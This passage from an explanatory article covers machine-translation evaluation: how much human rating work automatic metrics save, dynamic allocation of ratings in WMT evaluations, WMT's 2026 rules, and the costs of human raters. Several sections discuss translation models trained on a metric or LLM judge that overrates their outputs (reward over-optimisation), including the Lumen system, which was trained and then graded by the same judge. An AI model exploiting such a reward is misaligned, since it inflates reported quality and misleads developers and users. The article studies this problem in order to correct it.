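ratings without a metric, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The share of ratings saved is therefore r². In the example, r is about 0.67 if the metric's scores also have a standard deviation of 15, which gives a saving of about 44%.

### How much work metrics save

Real metrics save much less than that. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the method to six WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024, with 11 to 17 systems each. For every pair of systems, it used the difference between their scores on the same segment. The table shows the average share of ratings saved.

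| Evaluation | Best metric | Saved by best | Saved by COMET | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX XL | 15.5% | 14.0% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX XXL | 13.5% | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
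| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 4.3% |

Even the best metric saved less than a fifth of the rating work. The saving is the square of the metric's correlation with human ratings, so a correlation of about 0.39 saves only 15%. Metrics also tracked the differences between two systems less well than each system's own scores, probably because metric scores partly reflect how hard the source text is, and that cancels out in a difference. Rating both systems on the same segments was still better, since using different segments for each raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the evaluation.

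A metric's system-level agreement with human ratings may be a poor guide to how many ratings it will save. On the 2022 English–German data, a 2020 version of COMET had the highest system-level agreement, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, but came tenth for ratings saved. The ranking by savings was closer to rankings based on individual segments. No type of metric was reliably best. On Czech–Ukrainian, BLEU saved more ratings than the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which saved only 2.5%.

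Gao, Sicilia and Shi also checked whether the method's margins of error were accurate. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones from the WMT data and compared each estimate with the result from all the ratings. The 95% intervals computed from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than the intervals from human ratings alone.

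The standard test is less reliable on very small samples. In simulations with 20 rated segments, it found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times to see how large a result chance can produce, stayed close to 5%.

### Spending ratings where the order is uncertain

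An organiser with 20 systems can save more effort by choosing which systems to rate most often. Rating every system equally often uses as many ratings to order the two worst systems as to order the two best.

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) use the ratings collected so far to choose which system to rate next. Raters first score every system on five texts. A program then picks systems at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With four systems and 1,000 ratings, if the order never changed, the leader would get about 480 ratings and the others 240, 160 and 120.

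Another of their methods takes account of how close the systems are. If systems a and b have average human scores of h_a and h_b from n_a and n_b ratings, the chance that their current order is right is roughly

Φ(|h_a − h_b| / √(σ_a²/n_a + σ_b²/n_b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a system's ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 2 points, standard deviations of 20 and 100 ratings each, this is about 76%. With 400 ratings each, it rises to 92%. For a gap of 20 points, it is practically 100% after the first 100, so further ratings would be wasted. The program gives the next rating to the system for which it expects the largest increase in certainty, with more weight on the top of the ranking.

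Zouhar and colleagues tested the methods by replaying 37 WMT evaluations from 2023 to 2025, with about 290,000 ratings in total. They used a version of Kendall's tau that gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. Averaged over different budgets, equal allocation scored 0.924, sampling by rank 0.951 and the method based on gaps 0.950. A program that chose one step at a time but could look up all the ratings in advance also scored 0.951.

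A metric can help by choosing which texts people rate. When raters started with the texts that appeared hardest based on their MetricX scores, adjusted for how long each took to rate, equal allocation improved to 0.942 and sampling by rank to 0.962. The second result needs a statistical model that separates a system's quality from the difficulty of its texts, because some systems get ratings on more texts than others. Using a flawed metric to choose texts is fairly safe, since people still decide the scores.

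The drawback is that weak systems are ranked less precisely. Raters may also become stricter as the evaluation goes on, because they see more and more good translations. Replaying old ratings can't show whether this happens.

### An old correction doesn't fit a new system

If the developer in the first example trains the system on the metric, its average metric score might rise from 84 to 90. Subtracting the old correction of 6 gives 84, an apparent gain of 6 points over the old estimate of 78. But suppose raters score 200 of the new translations, and the metric scores are now 13 points above their ratings on average. The right estimate is then 77. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.1, so the one-point drop could be chance, but the data rule out a gain of 6.

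The correction is valid only for outputs like those that people rated, and training on a metric tends to produce outputs that the metric overrates more. For the same reason, raters have to score the selected translations in best-of-n, not a random candidate for each source. Applying the same correction to all competing systems doesn't help compare them, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have been at the top of the automatic ranking.

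If the developer collects fresh human ratings, the method still works fairly well when the metric fails. When the metric's scores no longer follow human scores on the new outputs, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies on the human ratings. The estimate is still sound, but the metric no longer reduces the number of ratings the developer needs.

### Fresh ratings for a reward model

Correcting a reward model's average score doesn't repair it, because subtracting 6 points from every output's score changes neither the winner in best-of-n nor the advantages used in reinforcement learning. The new ratings have to change which outputs score highest, so developers need to refit the reward model to them. The ReST paper recommended refitting but didn't test it. The 2026 survey found that repeated refitting slows over-optimisation, which supports the same advice for language models, but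 that finding doesn't show how many new ratings a given policy needs.

Training on new outputs doesn't solve the problem without new human ratings. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter translation system trained on scores from a prompted judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At each update, the current version of Lumen produced eight translations of a source text. The training program paired the highest-scoring translation with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and trained Lumen to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The training examples changed as Lumen did, but the judge stayed the same, so nothing corrected its mistakes in scoring the new translations.

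Developers can catch some of these mistakes by combining automatic judges with human ratings. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere. Reinforcement learning on a language model's judgements barely changed the model's average score across 14 languages, from 80.1 to 80.0. It made translations more accurate in meaning but worsened translation for a few languages with little training data, which the team attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final round of preference training, aimed at the problem languages and abilities, raised the average to 81.8. All these scores came from a prompted judge, so they are weak evidence of how much people would notice the changes.

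Early human evaluation showed that the model had trouble with tone, formality and idioms. The team then collected examples of formal and informal language in eight languages and built about 512,000 training examples for idioms. A modest number of human ratings can be very useful if they show developers what their automatic scores miss.

A random sample is good for estimating an average but can easily miss a rare flaw that best-of-n would often select. Raters should therefore also see the highest-scoring outputs and those on which scorers disagree. These extra ratings are useful for refitting the reward model, but the developer should leave them out of the simple average because they aren't a random sample.

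### Keeping an evaluator out of training

Between rounds of human rating, developers can use a second scorer, kept out of training, to watch for problems. It is separate only if they also avoid using it to filter training data, choose among outputs or decide which version of the model to keep. If they keep the version with the highest score, that score will overstate its quality, even if all the saved versions are equally good.

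WMT's human results weren't available when Wang and colleagues wrote their report on Lumen, so they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same judge that had supplied the training reward, to grade the translations from 1 to 5. Lumen averaged 4.60, compared with 4.63 for GPT-5.5 and 4.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grading instructions differed from those used in training, but the judge probably still gave high scores to the same kinds of translation. The team had also filtered its training data with xCOMET-XXL, so a high xCOMET score wouldn't have been independent evidence either.

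Kim and colleagues provide somewhat better support, because their judge, based on GPT-4.1 mini, also consistently placed Lumen near the top. A model from another company is less likely to share all of DeepSeek's preferences, though it may still share many, as Gehrmann's comparison of Gemini and GPT-5 suggests. Learned metrics fitted to the same WMT ratings have a similar problem. Developers can measure the overlap by checking whether the two scorers overrate the same human-rated outputs.

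When two automatic metrics disagree, their scores don't show which one is right. GEMBA scored Cohere's new translation model well above the general model it is based on, at 83.6 compared with 76.5. On a different set of texts, xCOMET-XL scored the translation model slightly below the general model, at 80.6 compared with 81.0. Google Translate scored 80.8 on xCOMET-XL but only 68.2 on GEMBA. Both comparisons of Cohere's models are open to doubt, because the team used GEMBA-style scores to select training data and xCOMET has known weaknesses. Some human ratings of these systems would be more useful than a third automatic score.

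### WMT's rules for 2026

After two years in which automatic rankings overrated the leading entry, WMT's organisers dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, promised participants human ratings for every system, which amounts to setting λ to zero in the formula.

WMT (2026) allowed two exceptions. The organisers could leave out obviously broken systems, and if they received an extremely large number of entries, they could remove the worst ones from the open category. They would keep every entry in the constrained category, which is for systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters whose developers release the weights.

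Rating so many systems is affordable only if the weak ones get few ratings. WMT therefore combined cESA with dynamic sampling, which shows raters translations from the weaker systems "less and less". The report on the evaluation, by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

Dynamic sampling and cESA could interfere with each other. In cESA, a stronger translation slightly lowers the score of the one shown beside it. As dynamic sampling goes on, more of the neighbours are strong, so a system might get slightly lower scores late in the evaluation than early on. Weak systems would get most of their ratings early, when their neighbours are weaker. This could narrow the gap between strong and weak systems a little, but it is unlikely to matter much except for near-ties.

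### Costs and shared blind spots

Professionals in the cESA trial needed 53.7 seconds per segment. At that rate, 200 ratings take about three hours, which is manageable for one system, but rating 20 systems in each of 21 language pairs would take about 1,250 hours. A metric that cut rating time by 15% would save about 190 hours across all those systems, but only 27 minutes for a developer testing a single system.

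Sometimes no human raters are available. WMT removed English–Korean from its 2026 metrics task because the organisers couldn't obtain human ratings, and English–Japanese because they might not be able to. Without human ratings for a language pair, adding more automatic scores can't supply the missing correction.

The correction also depends on how accurate the raters are, because it moves the estimate towards their average score even when that score is wrong. If a metric penalises wrong years and the raters overlook them, the correction removes a penalty that the translations deserved. WMT's ESA raters missed most of the errors that skilled translators marked.

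It may therefore be better to buy fewer ratings from better raters. Suppose 1,000 ordinary ratings cost as much as 200 expert ones, and ordinary raters score a system 3 points too high on average. The estimate from the ordinary ratings would have a typical error of about 3.1 points, almost all of it due to bias. With the metric from the first example, the estimate from 200 unbiased expert ratings would have a typical error of about 1.1 points.

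When Cohere's team trained its model to mark translation errors, training on human annotations alone gave results only slightly better than the untrained baseline. The team suspected that the annotations were inconsistent and used labels from a strong language model instead. A model trained on such labels can learn to be more consistent, but it is also likely to miss the errors that the labelling model misses.
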